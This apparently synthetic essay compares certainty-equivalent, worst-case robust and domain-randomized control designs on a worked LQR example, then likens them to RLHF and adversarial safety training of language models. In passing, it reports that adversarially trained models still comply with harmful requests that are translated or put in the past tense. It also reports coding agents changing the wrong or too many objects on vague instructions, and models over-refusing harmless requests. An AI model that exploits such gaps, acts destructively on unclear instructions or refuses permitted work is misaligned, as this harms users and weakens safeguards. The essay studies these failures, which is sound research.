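# Trading capability against reliability when training AI under specification uncertainty

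## What specification uncertainty is, and three ways to design for it

A designer faces specification uncertainty when they must finish a system before fully knowing what conditions it will meet or what behaviour people will want from it in those conditions. Engineers have always faced this, for example when they design a crane's controller before knowing the weight of every load. Companies that train AI systems face it on a larger scale, because other people use their models in places and for jobs that the trainers never listed.

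Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines by feedback, offers three main ways to design under uncertainty. In *certainty equivalence*, the designer acts as if the best estimate were the truth. In *worst-case robust control*, the designer defines a set of possible systems and chooses the controller whose worst result over that set is least bad. In *domain randomization*, the designer trains the controller on environments drawn at random from a chosen distribution, aiming to do well on average across them. One can calculate exactly what the designer gives up with each choice in simple problems. It is far less clear whether those calculations tell us much about safety training for a language model, and a good deal depends on what the designer doesn't know.

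### Unknown conditions and unknown intentions

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a designer who does not know the rules by which the environment changes, its state when the system starts, or the reward function, a numerical score that represents the designer's preferences. The rules and the starting state are *deployment conditions*, and the reward function stands for *intended behaviour*.

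Marklund and colleagues use "specification uncertainty" more narrowly, for the uncertainty a designer can have even with all the facts about the world, because nobody has yet spent the time to write those facts down as a program. They assume that all uncertainty about preferences is of this kind, so people with enough time could state exactly what they want. That assumption is optimistic, but it points to a practical difference. An engineer can resolve uncertainty about a floor's friction by measuring it, but no measurement of the floor will show what the owner meant by "tidy up".

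A robot's battery voltage is one example of an unknown condition, discussed in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how simulators differ from real machines. Motor torque scales with battery voltage, which drops under load and varies with temperature and age, but simulators rarely model any of this. A robot that learned in simulation to accelerate a joint hard may then command more torque than its real motor can deliver. The survey distinguishes the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the *performance gap*, the difference in how well a given robot performs in them. Nobody can remove the reality gap entirely, but a controller that tolerates the mismatch can keep the performance gap small.

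For language models, the counterpart is the unpredictability of real software. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are language models that act by calling outside tools. In live use, a typing error can produce the name of a tool that doesn't exist, two servers can offer different tools under the same name, and a call can time out. The paper tested 21 models against 22 such disturbances, each based on a documented bug or a published study. Noise in the text the models read reduced accuracy by less than 5%, while misleading tool descriptions reduced it by roughly 40% and failures during execution by roughly 30%. Any trainer could have guessed that tools sometimes fail, but it would have been much harder to predict which ones would fail and how often.

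Uncertainty about intentions is different because it can remain even when every part of the machine works. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a surgeon who tells a robot "Pass me the vial" when the tray holds both a harmless herbal extract and a lethal dose of anaesthetic. A milder example from the paper is "deal with the cup", which might mean to set it upright, move it or throw it away. The robot could not work out which was meant from even a perfect model of the cup's physics.

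*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in language models experimentally. The experiment covered 69 kinds of routine maintenance job, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or rolling back a release, and varied how vague the instruction was while keeping the environment and the correct action fixed. Across five combinations of agent software and model, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted ended with a change to the wrong object or a change broader than the job required. Vagueness about the target caused many of these errors. Hints that a mistake would be far-reaching and irreversible hardly made the agents less likely to act. The researchers had switched off the usual step in which a person approves each action, so the figures describe autonomous use, but the agents could still ask questions before acting.

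Both kinds of ignorance can also occur in one task. A robot may practise fitting a part in a simulator that counts an insertion as a success once the part reaches the right depth, even if the part would not hold in a real fixture. *Physical AI* (2026) classes this as an "objective gap", separate from any error in the simulated dynamics. Better physics would not fix the scoring. Language model developers try to define intended behaviour in written specifications, but these have flaws too. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that testing twelve models on more than 300,000 dilemmas revealed ambiguous passages and contradictions between principles.

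*Capability* here means how well a system performs when the designer's estimate is right, and *reliability* means how well it performs when the estimate is wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" more broadly, to include consistency between repeated runs and a system's ability to predict its own failures. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in overall reliability. Their measure of robustness, which is close to the narrower sense of reliability used here, is accuracy under altered conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. A developer can raise normal accuracy a great deal without changing this ratio. The ratio alone would be a poor target, because a system that performs equally badly under all conditions scores 1.

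### The three rules as formulas

A *policy* is a rule that turns what a system has observed into what it does next. Control engineers usually call it a controller and write it K. A *cost* is a number for how badly the policy does, so lower is better; machine-learning researchers more often speak of reward, which is the same thing with the sign reversed. Let θ (theta) stand for everything the designer is unsure about, and let C(K, θ) be the cost of policy K if θ is the truth. The designer has a best estimate, θ̂, and perhaps also an *uncertainty set* G, the collection of all values of θ that the designer treats as possible. The rules are then:

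- Certainty equivalence: choose K to minimise C(K, θ̂).
- Worst-case robust control: choose K to minimise [ max of C(K, θ) over all θ in G ].
- Domain randomization: choose K to minimise [ average of C(K, θ) over θ drawn from a distribution D ].

Matni, Pappas and Recht compare the three rules in this form in *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. They rate certainty equivalence unreliable when data are scarce, and robust control reliable but overly conservative. They rate domain randomization both reliable and high-performing, though this rating depends on a good choice of D.

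Some systems have a high cost even under the best controller, so raw cost is not always the fairest measure of a controller. *Excess cost* corrects for this by subtracting the cost of the best controller for the true system from the cost of the chosen controller on that system. *Regret* is the same shortfall measured in any environment the designer considers, whether or not it is the true one. To limit regret, a designer can use the *minimax regret* rule, which chooses the policy whose largest regret over G is smallest.

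Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, warns that people confuse guarding against the worst payoff with guarding against the worst regret. An economic example in *Structural models for policy-making* (Eisenhauer, Gabler and colleagues, 2021) shows that the two aims can lead to different choices. It compares two public policies whose payoffs depend on one uncertain number θ, which is estimated at 3 and has an uncertainty set from 1.76 to 4.23. One policy's payoff is e^θ and the other's is 29.08 − 3θ. At the estimate both payoffs are about 20, so certainty equivalence gives no reason to prefer either. The exponential policy's payoff could be as low as 5.8, against a minimum of 16.4 for the linear policy, so a planner who guards against the worst payoff picks the linear one. But when θ is high, the linear policy could fall 52 short of the exponential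 one, while the exponential policy can never fall more than 18 short of the linear one. A planner who guards against the worst regret therefore picks the exponential policy, as does one who averages evenly over the set. All the planners have the same information, and each choice is correct for that planner's aim.

All the rules depend on a list of possible states, which Manski calls a list of "known unknowns", and they offer no guidance on possibilities that the designer left off it. When the truth lies outside everything the designer's model allows, the problem is called *misspecification*.

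In principle, θ can include goals as well as physical facts. If a designer knows the environment but is unsure which of several reward functions is right, a fixed policy's average expected score across them equals its expected score under the averaged reward function. Averaging over goals therefore gives the same policy as certainty equivalence with a single, blended goal. This shortcut doesn't work for uncertain dynamics, because a policy's average cost across possible dynamics generally differs from its cost under the average dynamics. The argument assumes that the policy learns nothing about the goal while running, so it doesn't cover an agent that can ask the user "which vial?", though asking is often sensible.

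### One system, three designs

The standard test problem of control theory is the *linear quadratic regulator*, or LQR. Its dynamics are linear, with the next state equal to A times the present state, plus B times the control input, plus random noise. The cost is quadratic in both state and input, averaged over a long run, so it rises when the system drifts further from zero and when the controller uses more effort to push it back. The best controller for a known system is also linear and sets the input to a fixed *gain* times the state.

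Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, include a one-dimensional case that fits on a page. The state x changes by

x′ = a·x + u + noise of variance 1,

and each step costs x² + 1000u². Effort is expensive, so a good controller uses little of it. The true a is 1.05, which means that without control any deviation grows by 5% a step. The designer's estimate is 1.01. Fujinami and colleagues supply this setting, the certainty-equivalent gain and the wide range of a that comes up below. The other figures follow from the formulas in the next two paragraphs.

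With input u = k·x, the system becomes x′ = (a + k)·x + noise. If a + k lies between −1 and 1, disturbances die away and the variance v of the state settles where v = (a + k)²·v + 1, that is, at v = 1 / (1 − (a + k)²). The long-run cost per step is therefore

C(k, a) = (1 + 1000k²) / (1 − (a + k)²).

If a + k lies outside that range, or exactly on its edge, the variance grows without limit and the cost is infinite.

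The best gain for a known a comes from the Riccati equation, which in one dimension is a quadratic: p² − (1000(a² − 1) + 1)·p − 1000 = 0. Its positive root p is the lowest achievable cost, and the gain k = −a·p / (p + 1000) achieves it. For the true value a = 1.05, the expression in the outer parentheses equals 103.5, so p = (103.5 + √(103.5² + 4000)) / 2, or about 112.4, and k is about −0.106. This minimum cost is the benchmark for every design below.

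*Certainty equivalence* puts the estimate 1.01 into the same formulas, which gives a bracket of 21.1, a predicted cost of 43.9 and a gain of −0.042. On the true system, a + k is 1.05 − 0.042 = 1.008, so the cost is infinite. Deviations double only about every 90 steps, so a short trial might not reveal the failure.

*Worst-case robust control.* Suppose the designer believes that a lies between 1.00 and 1.10. For any moderate gain, the cost is highest at a = 1.10, so the worst-case design is the best design for that value. The bracket is 211, p is 215.6 and the gain is −0.195. On the true system, a + k is 0.855 and the cost is (1 + 38.1) / (1 − 0.731), about 145, which is 33 (29%) above the optimum.

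*Domain randomization.* In *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026) replace the average over a distribution with an average over a finite list of sampled systems. If the list is a = 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10, with equal weights, a numerical search finds the lowest average cost at a gain of −0.159. The three costs are then about 90, 127 and 230, with a mean of 149, compared with a mean of 157 at the worst-case gain of −0.195. The cost on the true system is about 127, an excess of 15.

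The robust rule that Fujinami and colleagues analyse minimises the largest excess cost, or regret, over the set, whereas the textbook rule minimises the largest cost. They call their choice nonstandard and say that it simplifies the analysis. Over the range from 1.00 to 1.10, their rule gives a gain of −0.140, at which the regret is equal at both ends, at about 47. The cost on the true system is then about 120, lower than for either of the other cautious designs.

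| Design | Gain | Cost if a = 1.01 (estimate right) | Cost if a = 1.05 (the truth) | Cost if a = 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | −0.042 | 44 | infinite | infinite |
| Minimax regret | −0.140 | 85 | 120 | 263 |
| Domain randomization | −0.159 | 95 | 127 | 230 |
| Worst-case cost | −0.195 | 116 | 145 | 216 |
| Best design for each a | varies | 44 | 112 | 216 |

The column for a = 1.01 measures capability, and the two columns to its right measure reliability. If the estimate had been correct, the worst-case design's cost would have been more than two and a half times that of certainty equivalence. The worst-case design accepts this higher cost to protect against a wrong estimate, and in this case the protection helps because the estimate is wrong.

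A slightly better estimate would have changed the comparison. With an estimate of 1.03, the certainty-equivalent gain stabilizes the true system at a cost of 142, slightly lower than the worst-case design's. With 1.04, the cost falls to 117, lower than that of every cautious design in the table. Estimates below about 1.016 lead to an infinite cost, so the case for caution depends on how likely an error that large is, and therefore on how quickly each design improves as data accumulate.

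How cautious a design is also depends on which values of a the designer includes in the set. Fujinami and colleagues point out that the best gain for a = 1.8 stabilizes the system for every a from 0.3 to 1.8. That gain is −1.24, and its cost on the true system is about 1,611, more than fourteen times the optimum. At a = 0.3, such a strong push makes the system overshoot badly, and the cost rises to around 14,400, so this gain is not quite the worst-case design for the range. The gain that minimises the worst cost is −1.05, which gives a cost of about 2,520 at both ends. Its cost on the true system is about 1,104, roughly ten times the optimum, because it also protects against values of a that never occur.

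Averaging helps little here. The gain with the lowest average cost over a = 0.3, 1.05 and 1.8 is −0.97, and it gives the true system a cost of about 950. If the gain fails to stabilize even one system on the list, the average cost is infinite, so it must stabilize all of them, however improbable. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie have to assume that such a gain exists, and they note that it does when the systems are similar enough. In this one-dimensional problem, that means the values of a must span less than 2.

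A set can also be too small to include the true system, in which case the worst-case guarantee does not cover it. Suppose the designer trusts the estimate to within 0.005 and guards against every a from 1.005 to 1.015. The worst-case gain is −0.049, so a + k is 1.001 on the true system and the cost is infinite again.

### Possible counterparts in safety training

Each rule roughly corresponds to a method that developers use on language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, fit a *reward model* that predicts those choices, and then train the language model to score well on it. If the reward model gives no measure of uncertainty, training treats all its estimates "as equally trustworthy", as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) puts it. This is essentially certainty equivalence, although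 developers usually add some caution by penalizing the language model for straying far from the starting model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes alternatives that use several reward models and take either the mean of their scores, which corresponds to averaging over goals, or the minimum, which corresponds to worst-case design over goals.

*Adversarial training* resembles worst-case control. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) describes it as a min-max problem in which an inner search looks for the input on which the model does worst, and an outer step adjusts the model to do better on it. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) starts from a hybrid formula, which takes the maximum over small changes to each prompt and then the average over prompts. Its experiments limit the number of search steps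 but not the size of the changes, so the uncertainty set has no definite edge, unlike the interval from 1.00 to 1.10. The paper also notes that adversarially trained models still comply when someone translates a harmful request or puts it in the past tense, much as the designer with too narrow an interval was unprepared for a = 1.05. Too wide a set likely corresponds to over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

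Zhou and colleagues explicitly borrowed domain randomization from robotics. They trained a small model on tool-use tasks with 16 types of added disturbance, all weighted equally. They chose both the types and the weights, and nobody knows how often each type occurs in real use. A model trained on varied conditions may also learn a goal that fits the training tasks but isn't the intended one, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.

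These pairings are analogies. No theorem carries the LQR results over to language models, and each pairing needs testing against evidence.

| Design rule | Safety training that resembles it (analogy, to be tested) | Where the likeness is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | RLHF against a single reward model (*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*) | The penalty for straying from the starting model adds some caution |
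| Worst-case robust control | Adversarial training (Hu and colleagues) | The search finds strong attacks, with no proof that they are the worst; the outer step averages over prompts |
| Domain randomization | Training on randomly disturbed tasks (Zhou and colleagues) | Researchers pick the disturbances without knowing how often each occurs in use |

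## The case for optimising against the best estimate

In the one-dimensional example, certainty equivalence failed when the estimate was poor but beat every cautious design when the estimate was slightly better. Control theorists have worked out fairly precisely when it does well. Acting on the best estimate is exactly optimal for one class of problems, and for a much wider class, no other method can do much better once the designer has enough data.

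### Problems in which the rule is exactly optimal

The idea comes from economics. *Certainty equivalence*, a set of lecture notes, traces the term to a 1956 paper by Herbert Simon and a similar result to Henri Theil's work in 1954. *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (Theil, 1957) considers a policy maker who acts over several periods and learns more along the way. The full plan is complicated because each later action depends on information that has not yet arrived. Under certain conditions, however, the best action in the first period is the one that would be best if every uncertain quantity were to equal its mean. Theil's *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* credits this first-period theorem to Simon and mentions an application to a paint factory. Under the theorem's conditions, the factory's manager needs to know the average of future orders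 but not how widely they might vary.

The conditions are linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and noise that simply adds to the state. Chuang, Danielson and Borrelli (2014), in *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems*, give a short proof, which is easiest to follow in one dimension. Suppose that being in state x will cost q·x² in future. The next state is s + d, where s is the point to which the controller steers the system and d is random noise with mean zero. The expected future cost is then

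q·s² + 2q·s·(average of d) + q·(average of d²).

The middle term is zero because the noise has mean zero, and the last term does not depend on s. Noise therefore raises the expected future cost by the same amount whatever the controller does, so the best action is the same as it would be without noise. The resulting cost is again quadratic, so the same argument applies at each earlier step, back to the first.

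If the state or the input has hard limits, the rule stays optimal only in parts of the state space. Chuang and colleagues wrote an algorithm to find those parts. For a building's radiant heating and cooling system, those parts covered the whole operating range.

Certainty equivalence can also fail when the cost function is different, as an example from the lecture notes shows. A designer must choose −1 or +1, and the cost is the distance between that choice and a random number, which is −1 with probability 99% and 99 with probability 1%. The random number's mean is 0, halfway between the two choices, so certainty equivalence gives no reason to prefer either. But the average cost is 1 for −1 and 2.96 for +1. If the cost were the squared distance instead, both choices would have the same average cost, so it wouldn't matter which one the designer picked.

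Hansen and Sargent describe the practical benefit in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*. A planner can first solve the problem as if the future were known, then substitute the best forecasts for the unknown values. Even a planner who fears the model is wrong can keep the first step unchanged and adjust only the forecasts.

### Why a small modelling error costs so little

The exact theorem covers unpredictable noise, but the designer in the one-dimensional example was also wrong about the dynamics. The effect of an error in a is proportional to the current state, which the controller influences, so the error doesn't add a fixed amount to the cost as noise does. Certainty equivalence is then only approximately optimal.

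Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved how good the approximation is for the LQR problem. Let ε (epsilon) be an upper limit on the error in the estimates of A and B. The designer knows the cost function and uses certainty equivalence. Once ε is small enough,

excess cost ≤ C·ε²,

where C depends on the system but not on the error.

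The proof first shows that the gain is wrong by at most a constant times ε, because the solution of the Riccati equation changes smoothly as the estimates change. It then uses an exact formula for what a wrong gain costs. In the one-dimensional system, the formula is

excess cost = v·(1000 + p)·(k − k*)²,

where k is the gain in use, k* the best gain, p the lowest achievable cost and v the variance of the state under k. The squared term appears because the cost is flat at its minimum, much as the ground is level at the bottom of a valley and a small step to either side hardly changes one's height. A gain error proportional to ε therefore costs about ε². When the true a is 1.05, the formula gives an excess cost of 4.4 for an estimate that is 0.01 too low, 0.9 for one that is 0.005 too low and 0.2 for one that is 0.0025 too low. Halving the error cuts the excess cost to a quarter or slightly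 less.

After N experiments, the estimation error ε is typically proportional to 1/√N, so the excess cost of certainty equivalence is proportional to 1/N. With a hundred times as much data, the error falls to a tenth and the excess cost to a hundredth. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017) had proved in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* that the excess cost of a robust design is at most proportional to ε, which gives a rate of 1/√N. Part of that difference came from the analysis, since Fujinami and colleagues later proved a 1/N rate for a robust design too.

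Certainty equivalence also does well when the controller keeps learning while it runs. Mania and colleagues showed that, with some random experimentation, its total excess cost over T steps grows roughly as √T, which is nearly the best possible rate. The earlier guarantee for a learning controller based on the robust design grew as T to the power 2/3. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the first rate gives 1,000 and the second gives 10,000.

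*Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2021) shows that no other way of turning the same data into a controller can have a substantially faster rate than certainty equivalence. After T steps of data, the excess cost of certainty equivalence is at most about Φ/T, plus terms that shrink faster. Φ (phi) combines how much an error in each parameter would harm the task with how precisely the data determine that parameter. For any method that uses the same data, there is a system very close to the true one on which the method's average excess cost is at least a fixed fraction of Φ/T, again apart from smaller terms. The upper and lower limits match up to a constant and a logarithmic factor.

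The lower limit also applies to robust control and domain randomization, so given plenty of data, neither can improve on certainty equivalence by more than such a factor, even when judged by the worst case over nearby systems. A designer in this position may gain far more by collecting better data than by adding caution. In one family of systems that Wagenmaker and colleagues studied, experiments designed for the task outperformed general-purpose experiments by a factor that grows without limit as the system approaches instability.

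Their theorem assumes a system that is stable without control, a smooth cost, sufficiently informative data and a large T. It also covers certain nonlinear systems. Certainty equivalence is also more practical: designers can run it on large problems with ordinary gradient methods, whereas robust control is hard to compute even for linear systems.

### What happens before there is enough data

The theorem of Mania and colleagues holds only when ε is small enough. They stress that ε must be much smaller to guarantee that the certainty-equivalent controller stabilizes the system than to guarantee it for the robust design. Their bound contains the fifteenth power of Γ (gamma), which measures the size of the system's matrices, its optimal gain and its optimal cost. The corresponding bound for the robust design contains only the square. If Γ doubles, the first factor grows more than 32,000-fold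 and the second fourfold.

No single threshold works for all systems. Suppose the next state equals the present state plus 0.001 times the input. An estimate that is wrong by only 0.001 could imply that the input has no effect. The designer could not then compute a stabilizing gain.

These thresholds are sufficient but not necessary, and they can be extremely pessimistic. For the one-dimensional system, Fujinami and colleagues report that a general theorem guarantees stability only for errors up to about 2 × 10⁻¹³, yet the worked example tolerated estimates up to 0.034 too low. The theory therefore shows that a threshold exists but gives a poor estimate of its value.

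Dean and colleagues compared certainty-equivalent and robust controllers on a simulated system of three weakly linked states, each of which grows by about 1% a step without control. The designer had to estimate all 18 entries of A and B from runs of six steps with random inputs. They repeated the experiment 100 times. Even after 60 runs, the certainty-equivalent controller stabilized the true system in only about 80 of the 100 repetitions. The robust design found stabilizing controllers with less data. But when the certainty-equivalent controller did stabilize the system, it often performed better than the robust ones. So the robust design was the better choice with little data, and the certainty-equivalent one with more.

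The two designs also fail differently. The nominal calculation can produce an unstable controller without warning, although the designer can run separate checks. If the uncertainty is too large, the robust calculation has no solution, so the designer knows to collect more data. This warning is only as reliable as the designer's estimate of the error. Dean and colleagues estimated the error by a bootstrap, which refits the model to many simulated data sets, and their estimates were about twice the true errors, which made the design more cautious than necessary.

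Dean and colleagues also tried a compromise, in which the designer minimises the cost on the estimated system but accepts only controllers that provably stabilise every system in the uncertainty set. This performed nearly ten times better than minimising an upper bound on the worst cost. Mania and colleagues explain that it did so well when errors were small because the stability requirement then no longer rules out the controller the designer would have chosen anyway, so the compromise effectively becomes certainty equivalence. The most sensible way to use the ε² result seems to be to optimise for the best estimate and use caution to exclude disasters.

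### Controllers that cannot see the whole state

So far the controller has measured the state directly, but often it must infer the state from partial, noisy measurements. The standard version of this problem is called *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) control. The solution uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from past measurements, then applies the LQR gain to the estimate as if it were the true state. This is certainty equivalence again, and it is optimal if the model is correct.

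Engineers also want to know the *stability margins*, meaning how far the real system can differ from the model before the controlled system becomes unstable. An LQR controller that sees the whole state has guaranteed margins. For example, it tolerates an actuator, such as a motor, that delivers little more than half the intended force. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG has no such guarantee.

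Doyle's counterexample has two states, one input and one measurement. Let m be the actuator's true strength, which the model takes to be 1. The controlled system is unstable whenever m is greater than

1 + 1/(d·f), with d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q).

Here σ (sigma) is the intensity of the noise in the system, and q is the weight of state errors in the cost function. However small σ and q are, an actuator 6.25% stronger than modelled is enough to cause instability. If both are 60, then d and f are both 10, and an actuator more than 1% stronger than modelled is enough. As σ and q grow further, the margin shrinks towards zero. Engineers had often informally assumed a larger σ or q to make a controller more tolerant, but in this example doing so makes it less tolerant.

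Mania and colleagues proved an ε² result for LQG as well, and it is consistent with Doyle's. In their theorem, the tolerance for error depends on the system and may be tiny, while Doyle showed that no single tolerance holds for every system. A controller that is optimal for its model can still fail on a system that differs from that model by 1%, so Doyle concluded that designers must test the margins of each design.

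### What a safety trainer has and lacks

The case for certainty equivalence requires a correct model class, data from the system that will be controlled, a known objective, and the ability to correct errors before they do harm. Someone training a language model to behave safely usually has only some of these.

The model class is the most serious gap. In the LQR results, the true system is linear and only its coefficients are unknown, so more data bring the estimate closer to the truth. Fujinami and colleagues state this assumption and leave misspecification to future work. Nobody has a comparable description of how a language model will behave across all its uses. If the truth lies outside the model class, the error may stop shrinking however much data the trainer collects. The trainer also cannot calculate whether the error is small enough for the ε² argument to apply.

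Trainers don't know the objective exactly either, although a small error in it need not be fatal. Mania and colleagues' analysis of the Riccati equation also allows for small errors in the part of the cost that penalises the state. Wagenmaker and colleagues include the problem of inferring another agent's cost function from its behaviour, but they assume that the agent acts optimally for that cost. The people who rate a language model's answers are less consistent, and a reward model fitted to their ratings can be wrong in ways that more ratings of the same kind won't fix. Safety costs may also jump rather than vary smoothly, for example when a slightly wrong estimate makes an agent delete the wrong files. The argument from a flat minimum then no longer applies.

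Trainers have a great deal of data, but most of it comes from their own prompts and tests. A control engineer can often run the real machine with random inputs before designing the final controller. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a limited release, which provides data from real users but may include few rare or dangerous situations.

Whether people can correct errors in time depends on the use. A developer can often retrain a chatbot that gives clumsy or overcautious answers before it does much harm. Timely correction is harder with agents that act without approval, such as the coding agents that Ji and colleagues found changing the wrong objects. Even in linear systems, a learner that wants to improve faster has to experiment more and accept worse results along the way. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that a learner that keeps its total excess cost during learning near the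 minimum ends up with a controller whose excess cost shrinks only as 1/√T, instead of 1/T.

Certainty equivalence is therefore a reasonable default for behaviour that developers can measure often and correct easily, such as the tone or length of answers. The case for it is much weaker for rare and irreversible actions, because developers have little data on them and can't undo the harm from even a single error.

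## The case for guarding against the worst case

Worst-case design is control theory's main approach when data are scarce and a single failure can be disastrous, as in aircraft control. Interest in it grew after Doyle's *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* showed that LQG controllers can be fragile because they have no guaranteed stability margins. One remedy is to include the difference between the model and the real system in the optimisation.

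### What H-infinity control minimises

An LQR controller minimises the average cost under random noise. In *H-infinity control*, the designer instead imagines an opponent who chooses the disturbances, within a limit on their average power, and looks for the controller with the lowest worst-case cost. Problems that minimise a maximum are called *minimax* problems.

Suppose the next state equals the present state x plus the input u plus a disturbance, and the cost of each step is x² + u². The figures below follow from formulas in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The LQR gain is −0.618, and its cost per step is 1.618 under random noise of variance 1. An opponent with the same average power would push steadily in one direction, so the effects would accumulate and raise the cost to 3.618. The H-infinity gain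 is −1, which cancels the whole deviation at every step. Its cost is 2 under both the random noise and the opponent.

Lee and colleagues also study designs between these extremes. The controller faces both random noise and an opponent, which incurs a penalty of γ² for each unit of squared push. If the penalty is very high, the opponent does nothing and the best design is the LQR controller. As the penalty falls, the best design becomes more cautious. In this example, a penalty below 2 would let the opponent drive the cost to infinity whatever the controller did.

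| Opponent's charge γ² | Gain | Cost under random noise | Cost under the worst disturbance of equal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (LQR) | −0.618 | 1.618 | 3.618 |
| 10 | −0.667 | 1.625 | 3.250 |
| 3 | −0.823 | 1.731 | 2.477 |
| Approaching 2 (H-infinity) | −1 | 2 | 2 |

Guarding against disturbances also gives some protection against a wrong model. Apart from noise, the opponent's best push is a fixed multiple of the state the controller is steering toward, which has the same effect as an error in A and B. With a charge of 10, the multiple is 0.2, so the push in effect makes both coefficients 20% larger than they are in the model.

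Hansen and Sargent describe the same kind of game for an economic planner who distrusts a model. They show that this planner makes the same decisions as someone who fully trusts the model but dislikes risk. Unlike in ordinary LQR problems, the amount of noise affects this planner's best action. In their savings example, a consumer who fears that the income model is wrong saves more, exactly as a more patient consumer would.

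### What robustness costs when the model is right

In the table, a charge of 3 makes the controller 7% more expensive under random noise and 32% cheaper under the worst disturbance. Lee and colleagues proved general limits on the extra cost in normal conditions. It is at most proportional to

σ² / (γ⁴·ν)

and at least proportional to

σ²·η² / γ⁴,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The number ν (nu) measures how far the input can move the state in the direction in which it is hardest to move. The number η (eta) measures how strongly disturbances can move the system while the ordinary LQR controller is running. The upper limit holds only when γ is large enough, that is, for fairly mild caution.

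A little caution adds very little to the cost, because the extra cost shrinks roughly as 1/γ⁴. When the penalty γ² rises from 10 to 20 in the example, the extra cost falls from 0.0070 to 0.0016, roughly a quarter of its earlier value. The cost is flat near its minimum, which is also why certainty equivalence is efficient. Caution changes the gain by an amount proportional to 1/γ², and the cost rises with the square of that change.

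Because of the factor ν, caution can increase the cost more on systems that are hard to control. Lee and colleagues checked this on a simulated object with a position and a velocity. The input changes only the velocity, which changes the position at a rate ρ (rho). When ρ was small, the controller had little influence over the position, and the cautious and ordinary designs differed more in cost. In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect when the state is hard to infer from the measurements, and the trade-off was worse still when both difficulties were present. In one estimation example, their upper limit was several orders of magnitude too high, although the lower limit followed the true cost closely. These results are therefore more reliable for predicting trends than exact values.

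The team's simulations also show when caution improves performance. On a linear model of a Boeing 747, the ordinary controller performed best under purely random disturbances, with the mixed design close behind. When the average disturbance drifted slowly, the mixed design outperformed both the ordinary and the H-infinity controllers. In the later paper, Lee and colleagues balanced a pole on a cart using a camera. They designed the controllers for a linear approximation and ran them on the full nonlinear system, with slight random noise and no adversarial disturbance. The robust controller performed much better than the LQG controller at all three camera settings. Robustness helped even in ordinary operation because the linear model was slightly wrong throughout.

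Still, no design avoids the trade-off entirely. Feedback multiplies disturbances at each frequency by some factor. Lecture slides from the University of Minnesota describe Bode's integral theorem, which says that the logarithm of this factor, added up over all frequencies, is fixed by the unstable modes of the system and its controller. A designer who suppresses disturbances more at some frequencies must therefore accept less suppression, or amplification, at others. A high peak in the factor leaves less room for error in the model of the system.

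### Building a robust controller from data

An opponent's charge is an abstract way to express doubt. Fujinami and colleagues derive the uncertainty set from experiments instead. Their robust controller takes three steps:

1. Run N experiments with random inputs and fit the d unknown parameters by least squares, which gives the estimate θ̂.
2. Draw a confidence ellipsoid around the estimate: all θ for which (θ − θ̂)ᵀ(N·F̂)(θ − θ̂) ≤ 16(d + log(2/δ)). Here F̂ is the estimated information per experiment. Once N is large enough, the ellipsoid contains the true system with probability at least 1 − δ.
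3. Choose the controller whose largest regret over the ellipsoid is smallest.

The ellipsoid is long in directions that the data constrain weakly, and its width shrinks as 1/√N. With one parameter and δ = 5%, it is much wider than an ordinary 95% interval, extending 8.7 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of about 2.

The third step minimises worst-case regret rather than worst-case cost, which matters a great deal with a set this wide. In a one-parameter problem like the worked example, the textbook rule of minimising worst-case cost gives a controller designed for the highest-cost parameter value, at the edge of the set. With plentiful data, its average excess cost would be about 76 times that of certainty equivalence, or about 5 times if the set were an ordinary 95% interval. Minimising worst-case regret gives a gain near the middle of the set, because a system that has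 a high cost under every controller gets no extra weight.

For the regret rule, Fujinami and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ and enough data,

excess cost ≤ 64·(d + log(2/δ))·‖HF⁻¹‖ / N + terms that shrink faster.

The matrix H contains second derivatives that measure how sharply the cost on the true system rises when the designer works from slightly wrong parameters. F is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely one experiment determines each parameter, so F⁻¹/N is roughly the covariance of the estimation error. The product HF⁻¹ is large when the data are least informative about the parameters that most affect the cost.

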